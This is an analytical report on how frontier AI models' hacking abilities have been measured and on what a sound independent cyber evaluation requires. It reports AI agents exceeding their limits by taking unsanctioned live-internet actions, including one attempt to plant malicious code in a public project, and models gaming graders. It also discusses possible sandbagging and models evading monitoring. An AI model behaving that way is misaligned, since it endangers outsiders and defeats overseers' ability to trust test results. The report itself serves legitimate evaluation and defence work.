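Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 8% in the top row, by 31% in the middle row and by more than two to one in the bottom row. Each row suits a different purpose. Counting only the intended flaw is fairer for comparing models, because every model faces the same problem, and it helps a defender judge how serious a particular flaw is. An attacker doesn't care which flaw works, so 226 is a better guide to the threat to an unprotected system. The bottom row is more relevant to most banks, because they run systems with protections. Its figures may be slightly low, because Wang and colleagues did not repeat the tasks that had failed without protections.

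The ranking also depends on the target. GPT-5.5 exploited 22 of the Linux kernel flaws and Mythos Preview exploited 12. With protections on, GPT-5.5 still led 8 to 3. These are small numbers, but a bank that worries mostly about its Linux servers would have little reason to treat Mythos Preview as the more dangerous model.

Mythos Preview exploited 157 of 898 flaws, or about 17%. That percentage may understate its capability, because nobody knows how many of the flaws can be exploited at all. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that they would guess 60% to 70% with protections off. If the true figure is 65%, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the exploitable flaws.

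Anthropic's trials of Mythos Preview differed from the others in two ways. First, the model received an extra file of instructions, according to the ExploitGym paper by Wang and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues write that all models had identical prompts, but the ExploitGym paper is probably right, since it names the file. Second, a Claude model was the only judge, while most other models had two judges from different companies, and people settled disagreements.

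The judging probably made little difference. Wang and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with those of human experts on 58 runs. In 28 of these, the model had used an unrelated flaw, and the Claude judge wrongly accepted two of those runs. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would have been wrongly counted. There is no similar way to estimate the effect of the extra instructions.

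Later ExploitGym scores may not be comparable with these. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos Preview, reports results on a version with 869 tasks, in which each model judges its own exploits. Both changes may be justified, but a reader who compares the new scores with the old 157 would be comparing results from different tests.

### Benchmarks that have become too easy

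An honest score can mislead when a test is too easy to show how much models differ. Irregular, the testing company behind FrontierCyber, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on short hacking tasks and ten long scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports only small differences on the short tasks, because both models already did well on many of them. On the long scenarios, Astra succeeded 59% of the time and Sol 27%.

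GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks, and people concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated the model's capabilities. Epoch AI found that many of those benchmarks were close to saturated, and that some comparisons had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Two harder benchmarks, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, later showed a clear gap between the two models in the ability to build exploits.

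A benchmark can be saturated well below 100% if some of its tasks are faulty. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the descriptions in CyberGym are too vague to identify the flaw, and it suspects the real ceiling is lower still. The instructions don't make it very clear that the model must use the flaw described, and if any flaw counts, the best models can crash the target program in at least 95% of cases. So when Mythos Preview failed to reproduce 17% of CyberGym's flaws, it probably found a different flaw in many of those cases. Anthropic has since dropped CyberGym from its system cards because of saturation.

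Benchmarks now stop distinguishing between new models within months. In April, Anthropic's Firefox test clearly separated Mythos Preview from older models. On a later version of the test, Mythos 5.1 built a full exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, which leaves almost no room to measure improvement in the next model. In May, Mythos Preview's best single result on ExploitBench was 18 of 41 flaws. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100%.

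Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes David Slater of Armadin, a company that uses AI agents to test clients' security, who said public cyber benchmarks were already "totally saturated" by late 2025. He has a commercial interest in this claim because Armadin sells an alternative. But the results since then mostly support him, and even the benchmarks that were too hard for models in late 2025 have not stayed that way for long.

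A score of 100% can also mislead, because it shows only that a model has mastered the tasks in the test, not the skill as a whole. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or Astra may have learned something about the older ones in training, since their patches, and sometimes complete exploits, had been public for years. The two scores don't show which explanation is right, but a bank that wants to know how a model handles new flaws should give more weight to the 39%.

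### Scores that are too low

Most of these problems make a model look better than it is, though saturation can hide a strong model's lead. Other problems make a model look worse than it is, and these matter most to a bank trying to judge a threat.

Small token budgets are the best documented reason an honestly reported score can mislead. AISI limits each of its standard hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple harness. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* states that this understates what the best models can do. AISI accepts this because it wants to compare new models with old ones, and because success rates without the cap are too high for it to calculate a time horizon.

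AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, that task length rose to about 14 hours. The longest task in AISI's suite took 12 hours when AISI described it, so the higher figure may be partly an extrapolation, but the increase is still large.

The token cap distorts scores most on long tasks, because the number of tokens a model needs grows with the time a person would need. A model that runs out of tokens gets the same zero as one that lacks the skill to do the task. AISI's simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

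Newer models also gain more from a larger budget, so a low cap makes progress look slower than it is. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. ExploitGym's time limit had a similar effect. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours per task, Claude Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits well after the second hour.

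Attackers can afford these larger budgets. At the price the Bank for International Settlements bulletin gives for Mythos Preview, 50 million tokens would cost $2,500 to $5,000, which is very little for a criminal group targeting a bank. But a bigger budget doesn't always help. AISI found that it helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit to see if it succeeds. On a set of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

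Weak elicitation can also lower a score. Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best through better instructions, better tools or more attempts. On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 7 flaws, compared with 15 for the older Opus 4.6. According to the logs, Opus 4.7 often concluded that a flaw was impossible to exploit and stopped early. It might have done better if the testers had told it to keep going. Wang and colleagues gave every model only one attempt per task and no specialised hacking tools, and acknowledge that more attempts or better tools might raise the scores.

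Safety measures can reduce a score to zero. Most of ExploitGym's results come from versions of the models without the filters that ordinary customers get. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit. In 88.2% of cases, the filters blocked it before it had used any tools. Some models also refuse tasks because of their training. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, refused 23, even though the researchers had approved access for security work.

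A customer may unknowingly test a different model from the one they chose. Anthropic sells Mythos 5.1 to the general public as Claude Fable 5.1, with additional safeguards. If the safeguards detect a hacking task, most versions of the service pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 therefore scores almost the same as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, and Anthropic doesn't publish separate results for it. A bank that ran its own hacking test on Fable 5.1 would mostly learn about Opus 4.8. The result is useful if the bank wants to know what an ordinary customer can do, but not if it is worried about an attacker who gets hold of the unrestricted model.

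A model might also do badly on purpose. If it worked out that a high score would lead its developer to restrict it, it could fail tasks it was able to solve and stay below a limit such as OpenAI's line between "High" and "Critical". There is much less evidence for this than for the effect of small budgets or filters. OpenAI (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber ability, the first of its models to reach that level, so Astra did not avoid the rating by underperforming. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol was often aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment, which a model would have to do to fail selectively, but Sol used that awareness to cheat, which raises a score.

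Testers could look for deliberate failure in a model's chain of thought, but they might not find it there. OpenAI ran tests that pushed Astra to evade monitoring. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company concluded that auditors need methods that don't depend only on reading what the model writes.

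## What did outside testers find when they checked the claims?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the first outside test of Mythos Preview. It has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023, so it could compare the new model with many older ones. Its results, and those of the private firms that followed, support much of what Anthropic and OpenAI had claimed, but most of these results come from targets that are easier to attack than a bank.

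### The UK institute's tests from April to July

The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview solved its expert-level capture-the-flag tasks 73% of the time, averaged over five runs with up to 50 million tokens each. Expert is the highest of AISI's four difficulty levels. These tasks typically require at least ten years' experience in security, and no model could complete one before April 2025.

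AISI's simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers, and taking it over requires 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit.

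The model failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. AISI warned against concluding that the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the range's ordinary office IT section.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks and did about as well. It solved 71.4% of the expert tasks, according to Aldasoro and colleagues, and completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Anthropic also gave this version to its partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, so the April results probably understate the capabilities of the model those partners later had.

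Aldasoro and colleagues give Mythos Preview 68.6% on the expert tasks, not 73%, and don't explain the difference. They took their figures from AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5, published on 30 April. The token budget was 50 million in both cases, so it can't be the reason. The set of tasks may have changed slightly, since Aldasoro and colleagues count 95 tasks in AISI's full suite, which had 96 in July.

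Very little seems to have changed between the two Mythos Preview scores. If the suite had 14 expert tasks and each model attempted each task five times, 73%, 68.6% and 71.4% would correspond to 51, 48 and 50 successes out of 70. That is a guess, but it fits all three numbers, and it would mean that AISI reran or rescored a handful of attempts. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 on its April score and trails it on its later one. With about 70 attempts, however, a score near 70% has a margin of error of at least ten points either way, so neither lead is good evidence that one model is better.

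**Did the newer version improve?** Going from 3 to 6 successes looks like a doubling, but ten attempts are very few. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. If p is the observed rate, n the number of attempts and z = 1.96 (for 95% confidence), its limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

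For 3 successes in 10, the interval is (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it is about 31% to 83%, so the two intervals overlap considerably.

Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so a direct comparison of the two results is better. Together, the two versions succeeded in nine of 20 attempts. If they were equally good, the newer one would get six or more of those nine successes by chance about 18% of the time, so these runs don't establish an improvement. The newer version is probably still better, because it also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier one never did.

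The evidence for fast progress across models is much stronger than the evidence for any one comparison. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both performed well above even the faster trend. AISI can't say how far above, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a small limit of 2.5 million tokens.

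By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had overtaken both and had a better result than Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 both came close to completing The Last Ones.

### A network with better defences

The two ranges left out much of what protects a real company. They had no defensive tools, nobody monitored the network or responded to the attack, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The models also started with access to the network. At a bank, an alarm at the fifth step could end the attack, so a model that completed all 32 steps on a range while setting off alarms might fail early there. AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

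AISI planned harder cyber ranges, but in August it reported that AI agents in one cyber test had acted against real people outside their task, and it paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most testing around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

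AISI published the newest results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI did not plant a weak route for the models to find, as it had in earlier ranges, and it followed many of the practices that security teams recommend. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

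AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off:

| Model | Runs that solved Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The five hours in that headline, and the $50 often quoted with it, are from the fastest run. An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

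Sampling error is a minor concern because the Wilson interval for 12 successes in 12 attempts is 76% to 100%. AISI had expected the range to stay difficult for a long time, but both Astra models solved it the first time they tried. They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its ranges before. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model in AISI's July results, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, but the gap between it and its successors is hard to attribute to chance.

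There are still good reasons not to conclude from the result that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a bank. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to notice the attack and respond. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A smaller network gives an attacker fewer ways in, but it is also easier to navigate.

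AISI also made a set-up mistake that gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, though no passwords. They effectively started as an attacker who already had a foothold, so the test measured how well they could spread through a network rather than how well they could break into one. That is still useful to a bank, because security teams often assume that an attacker will eventually get in. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

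Some of the tests' limits could cause the results to understate the threat. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because models that passed a test might also have passed a harder one.

OpenAI had rated both Astra models "Critical" for cyber ability. Under its definition, a model can reach that level by producing working zero-day exploits, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI thinks the Zero Energy result supports the rating, particularly on the second ground. That seems right for this one network, though readers may disagree over whether a network with no security team counts as hardened.

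No Anthropic model has a published result on Zero Energy, so the test doesn't show that OpenAI is ahead. The progress since April also can't be expressed as a single number, because AISI can't say how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

Peter Haigh wrote in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the models' progress changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

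### What private firms found

AISI's networks were simulated. The companies' most striking claims concern real software, and here most of the outside evidence comes from private security firms.

The offensive security firm XBOW had ten experts test Mythos Preview and called it "a major advance", according to The Decoder. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. In XBOW's chart, Mythos Preview found about 11 flaws for each one it missed, against roughly 7.5 for GPT-5.5. This means they missed about 8% and 12% of flaws respectively, on XBOW's benchmark rather than a bank's own code.

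XBOW found that Mythos Preview was strong at reading code. The model discovered flaws in V8's sandbox, where earlier models had produced only false alarms. But many flaws come from how a system is configured, or from combining parts that are secure on their own. A model that only reads code can miss these. Even on benchmarks where the flaw was entirely in the code, Mythos Preview did worse without access to the running system than without the source code. A bank that gives a model its source code but no working copy of the system should expect worse results.

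The model was also weaker at judgement. XBOW rated it "mediocre" at deciding whether a command was safe to run, remarking "Technically right, practically wrong". XBOW also found that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often worked as well as using Mythos Preview, or better, for less money.

The most detailed evidence of how the Astra models perform on real software comes from Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the evaluation. On Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The Wilson intervals for the solve rates are 32% to 45% and 11% to 20%, so the difference is clear. During the evaluation, GPT-6 Astra also found several zero-days, including one in a widely used open-source database. Such a flaw matters to banks, which run many databases, because anyone who could reach a vulnerable server over the network could have used it to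 run commands and read the data.

Neither model solved any challenge at the "Elite" level, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The newer model, GPT-6 Astra, was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking in, but it scored about the same on Irregular's evasion tests (52% versus 51%). Because no one was monitoring AISI's ranges, these tests are the best available evidence of how the recent progress might carry over to a network with a security team, but the evidence is limited to one small group of tasks.

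Booz Allen, a US consulting firm that works on cyber defence, tested nine American and nine Chinese models on a defended network. The network ran Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many large organisations use to control who can log in to what. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* describes seven stages of an attack, from exploring the network to taking control of the whole directory. Only Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached the last stage. The firm scored each model on what its network logs and intrusion detection system recorded, not on the model's own report.

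This comes closer to a bank's conditions than The Last Ones, but Booz Allen deliberately gave the models no tools or supporting software, both of which an attacker would supply. Adding them may change the ranking considerably, and the title of The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* indicates that it did.

AISI has also used models for defence. Over two weeks, its staff used several models to search for security problems in a test copy of its research platform, which runs in a defended cloud environment. AISI reports that they found and fixed several real problems, including a previously unknown configuration error that let an attacker impersonate other users. AISI had missed this error even though it builds hacking tests, so an ordinary bank could reasonably expect a similar search to find something too.

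### The sceptics' case

Some well-known people in the field thought in April that Anthropic's claims were overblown, and they made several different arguments.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, dismissed the reaction as "drama". Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* reports his argument that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results. The technology investor Ramez Naam accepted that Mythos Preview was better than its predecessors but saw it as a "relatively normal LLM release" that continued the existing trend. Bruce Schneier and David Lie objected that Anthropic had shown its successes without its failures and false alarms, though they didn't deny that the model was capable.

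An experiment by the security firm Aisle supported LeCun's argument. American Banker reports that Aisle tested small, cheap models with public weights on the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and that they "recovered much of the same analysis". Stanislav Fort, Aisle's founder, concluded that AI's hacking ability is "jagged" and does not rise smoothly with a model's size or price. In his view, a defender's lasting advantage "is the system, not the model", meaning the harness and expertise around the model. Aisle has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells expertise, and companies that sell models have an interest in the opposite one.

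Aisle chose the flaws because Anthropic had already found them and published its analysis. The small models therefore only had to recognise flaws in code already picked out for them, which is much easier than searching for them. Mythos Preview had needed a thousand runs to find the OpenBSD bug.

Aisle's supporters reasonably reply that Anthropic's own harness also divided the work by file, so someone could run a small model on every file in a project for much less money. Whether that would work depends on how many false alarms the model raises. A model that reported a flaw in every file would catch every flaw Anthropic found, but it would be useless because engineers would have to check thousands of false reports. Testing only on code known to be faulty cannot distinguish such a model from a good one. Settling the dispute would require running both kinds of model on a whole project and counting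 false reports as well as real flaws.

Aisle's result is also about analyzing flaws, whereas an attacker needs to exploit them. On ExploitBench, only Mythos Preview took full control in more than one or two cases, even though the patch showed every model where the flaw was.

Naam's argument fits the evidence less well than it did in April. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both clearly exceeded its trend, but it couldn't tell whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend. After Zero Energy, a faster trend looks more likely. But the sceptics were right that Mythos Preview was not unique for long. Within weeks, a rival that anyone could buy did about as well on AISI's tests. XBOW also found that a cheaper model with more time often does just as well, which is close to what Fort had said.

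Schneier's objection has held up best. AISI and XBOW have since counted failures and misses, which partly answers it, but nobody outside Anthropic has published how many false alarms Mythos Preview raises when it searches a large body of ordinary company software.

### How far behind are the cheap models?

AISI has tested models with public weights on the same tasks as the restricted models, which gives a more direct answer to LeCun. Models with public weights also matter to banks because users can remove their safeguards and nobody can withdraw them once they are released.

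AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, examined two Chinese models. GLM-5.2, released in June, was the stronger. It matched Opus 4.6, a model four months older, on capture-the-flag tasks. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, a model seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the capture-the-flag tasks but fell behind the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range.

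AISI puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It regards the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges, and because a model might stall either from a lack of hacking skill or from an inability to keep a long plan going. AISI also didn't tune its set-up for these models, so they may be slightly better than they looked.

This evidence counts against LeCun's claim as he made it in April. The best cheap models of that time could match last year's leading models on single tasks, but they were a long way from completing a network attack. The evidence also means that a correct claim about Mythos Preview's lead stays correct for only a few months. If the gap stayed the same, models with public weights would catch up with Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI does not predict this, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5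 made unusually large jumps that the cheaper models might not repeat in the same time.

Safeguards did little to slow the two models down. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and AISI got round this by asking again.

They were also cheap to run, so a bank should not count on price to keep attackers away. At advertised prices, an attempt on The Last Ones with 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. It cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, far below the roughly $1,000 to $2,000 that Aldasoro and colleagues estimated for the same number of tokens with the later Opus 4.8. The difference is probably because a model rereads the same text many times during a long attack, and AI companies charge much less for text they have already processed. The median cost of $168 for solving Zero Energy also suggests that Aldasoro and colleagues' estimates are too high.

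### Traces in public data

If AI models find flaws on a large scale, public records should show it. Aldasoro and colleagues found that the number of security bugs Firefox fixed each month rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They also found that newly published critical flaws, those with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10, rose from about 7 a day in 2018–21 to 10 a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026.

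Both changes are consistent with the companies' claims but don't prove them. The Firefox figure covers bugs of every severity from every source, including those people found without AI. Aldasoro and colleagues leave open whether the pace will last or fall once the easier bugs are gone. They also caution that the number of published flaws depends on how much software there is and how many people look for flaws in it. A famous new model could easily prompt more people to look.

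Anthropic's reports to software makers can account for only part of the second increase. An extra ten critical flaws a day adds up to about 480 over those seven weeks. By November, maintainers had patched only 629 of the flaws Anthropic reported, of all severities. Anthropic's partners, who were searching their own products, and people using other models may account for more of the increase. The public records don't show who found a flaw or how.

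Attacks are harder still to trace. Aldasoro and colleagues report a marked rise in known data breaches in 2025, with more of them automated, but that was before Mythos Preview existed. The records are also incomplete and contain little about the tools attackers use. In autumn 2026, the NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks, though the methods were mostly not new.

### Where the main claims stand

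| Claim | Status in December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview finds and exploits flaws better than earlier models | Confirmed | The Decoder reports 42% fewer misses in XBOW's tests, and it led on ExploitBench |
| Mythos Preview can carry out a long attack alone | Confirmed for weakly defended networks | AI Security Institute: 3 of 10 attempts, starting with network access |
| Other models will soon have similar abilities | Confirmed for commercial models | GPT-5.5 did about as well within weeks; AISI put models with public weights four to seven months behind in July |
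| Mythos Preview is far ahead of its rivals | Narrowed | True in April for writing browser exploits, but not on AISI's tasks |
| The Astra models reach OpenAI's "Critical" level | Narrowed | AISI supports the rating, from one simulated network without a security team |
| Mythos Preview found thousands of severe flaws | Narrowed | Reviewers whom Anthropic paid confirmed most of those they checked, but nobody outside has checked the total |
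| Models can attack a live company without being caught | Untested | AISI's ranges had no one responding, and Irregular found no progress on evasion |
| Defenders will gain more than attackers in the long run | Untested | More fixes and more attacks have both followed, and no study has weighed them against each other |

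## What would a sound independent evaluation require?

Nobody has yet shown whether an AI model can attack a live company without getting caught, partly because the simulated networks in the best public tests had no security team. A test meant to settle that question has to be designed for it. Testers often run a benchmark they already have instead, and readers then treat the score as evidence for a larger claim.

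The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published an official guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It doesn't cover tests of agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, although the network thinks many of the guide's practices apply to them too. A model needs tools to hack anything, so a cyber evaluator has to combine this guide with advice from elsewhere.

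### Deciding what to test

Testers first need to write down the claim they are testing. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes claims about what a model can do at its best, whether it outperforms another model, and whether its safeguards hold against an attacker. To find a model's best performance, testers need the strongest harness a capable user would plausibly build. To compare two models, they need to give both the same tasks, scoring and budget. To test safeguards, they need an attacker as skilled and well funded as the one in the claim. Testers who use a comparison set-up to judge a threat will probably underestimate it, because a shared harness rarely brings out the best in every model.

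The claim also has to be precise enough for a test to disprove it. "The model is good at hacking" is too vague. A testable claim would be "Starting from one employee's computer, with 100 million tokens and a security team on duty, the model reaches the payments database in at least 10% of attempts." Writing the claim down before testing stops anyone from choosing one to fit the results.

The next step is to specify the exact version of the model, including its settings and safety filters, so that a result for one version isn't mistaken for a result for another. AISI's April and May results for Mythos Preview, for example, came from different versions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that versions usually change within weeks, which makes measurements hard to repeat. Other testers therefore need the developer to keep the old version available after releasing a new one.

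The target also needs a fixed version. Irregular takes a dated "snapshot" of its benchmark, which records the tasks, software versions, configurations and scoring rules. It compares models only within the same snapshot.

### Getting enough access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, testers can send the model requests and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of its internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. White-box access gives testers full access to the model, including the ability to retrain it. The paper suggests white-box access for models with a sudden jump in ability, which arguably describes Mythos Preview.

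For hacking tests, evaluators most need access to a version of the model without refusals or filters and to the model's written reasoning. Removing the refusals and filters keeps evaluators from mistaking a blocked model for an incapable one, and the reasoning can show whether the model failed at a task or declined to try. A developer can grant both kinds of access without revealing the model's internals.

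The reasoning can also change how testers interpret a good result, because it can reveal things the scores don't show. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, told GPT-5.5 in effect that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. According to OpenAI, the model still answered almost everything correctly, so it showed little sign of underperforming on purpose. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning contained clear signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none in the control samples.

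Testers also need time to find and fix their own mistakes. Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some other evaluations have lasted more than 20 working days.

Developers reasonably object that giving more access takes up staff time and creates a security risk. An unfiltered model is a hacking tool, and a tester's computers may be easier to break into than the developer's. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, researchers at RUSI, a British defence think tank, found that the risks of such access "remain poorly mapped and inadequately standardised". Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries already manage similar risks with temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and records of who opened what. Those measures protect documents and code well, but they don't stop a model from misbehaving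 during the test.

### Designing the tasks and the runs

Tasks should be private, so that models are less likely to have seen them in training, and should have known solutions. Without a known solution, evaluators can't tell whether a model failed because it lacked skill or because the task was impossible. This problem makes ExploitGym's scores hard to interpret. Before any model attempts a task, a person or script should complete it by the intended route.

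Requiring tasks to have known solutions makes a test less realistic, because real systems don't come with them. Irregular makes the opposite trade. It uses real phones and databases, and plants markers that reveal partial progress. For example, it installs an app with a unique name on a phone. A web browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are installed, so if the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past a security boundary. An evaluator could measure skill with private tasks that have known solutions, then add a few targets without them to check that the skill carries over to real systems.

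The evaluator should also settle the harness, the token budget and the number of runs before the scored test begins. Otherwise it can keep adjusting the set-up until a result looks impressive, or stop as soon as one does. Elicitation requires trying different set-ups, so the evaluator should do this on separate practice tasks, record every change, and then freeze the set-up.

Results depend heavily on the harness and the token budget. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges with a harness that preserved the important details of earlier work as a run grew longer. On AISI's ranges, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and they were still improving at 100 million. OpenAI recommends describing a score that is still improving at the largest budget tested as a lower bound.

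A sound evaluation needs human baselines to show how hard the tasks are, because a model that solves 10% of them might be weak or might be doing better than most professionals. If the claim is that a model helps unskilled attackers, testers need a controlled trial in which some people attempt an attack with the model and others use ordinary tools such as a search engine. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes this method.

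Defended targets keep testers from counting attacks as successes when a real security team would have stopped them. A tester could run the same range with and without such a team and compare the success rates. But the team would learn from each run, and using a new team each time would be expensive. Irregular suggests a cheaper extension, in which the model has to reach its goal without setting off specified alarms. This measures stealth but not how well people respond.

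### Containing the model

In July 2026, AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. It had switched off the developers' cyber filters and left internet access open so that the models could download tools. In 10 runs, models took unsanctioned action on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, a model tried to add malicious code to a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI's *Incident Report* states that its investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

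Nine of the ten runs in which a model overstepped involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which did so in about one in five of its 43 runs. The rate might be very different in another set-up. Some of the models had faulty instructions that made them believe they couldn't solve the task within its limits, and nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. But in some runs a model overstepped even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

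AISI's general security monitoring caught the problem only afterwards. AISI has since drawn up stricter rules for itself. Staff must justify internet access each time, a monitor must be able to stop a run in progress, and someone must check that each task can be solved by the intended route. A sound evaluation needs all three safeguards and a plain instruction about what is off limits.

Containment also protects the measurement. Some models in the July test found and used material that an earlier run had left on the public internet. The runs were therefore not independent, although the usual formulas for statistical uncertainty assume that they are.

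Tight limits on internet access can lower a model's score below what it would achieve for real attackers, who can use the whole internet. Testers can recover much of the difference by supplying local copies of tools and manuals, or by allowing access only to approved sites, as CAISI does.

### Checking and reporting the results

Someone has to read the transcripts after the runs. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours once human reviewers removed the successes that came from gaming the grader.

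People can't read thousands of long transcripts, and CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains how AI models can narrow down which ones to check. Several reviewer models each receive the transcript, the task's intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. Each scores its confidence in any suspected cheating from 1 to 10, and CAISI counts a detection when the average is at least 5. CAISI deliberately made its first reviewers oversensitive because people can dismiss false alarms but would never see the cases the reviewers missed. Transcript review can also reveal faulty tools and other problems that make a model fail unfairly.

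The report should then include the failures and the uncertainty. Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes a minimum standard. Evaluators should state:

- the purpose of the test and the situations it applies to;
- what they measured and how;
- the exact model and settings;
- the limits of the result, including its statistical uncertainty;
- any conflicts of interest.

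A sound evaluation would report confidence intervals so that readers don't mistake a small chance lead for a real difference. It would also count failures so that they can see how often the model raised false alarms.

Hacking results contain details that would help attackers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, lets a developer leave dangerous details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the report. This approach would have suited Anthropic's unpatched flaws, because an outside body could have counted and sampled them without the risk of making them public.

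### Proving that nobody altered the record

Even with a full report, readers must trust that the numbers came from the runs it describes. Anthropic's published hashes prove that certain documents existed, but not that the company kept every run. A chain of hashes provides stronger evidence because each record includes the hash of the one before it, so later deleting or editing a failed run breaks every link that follows.

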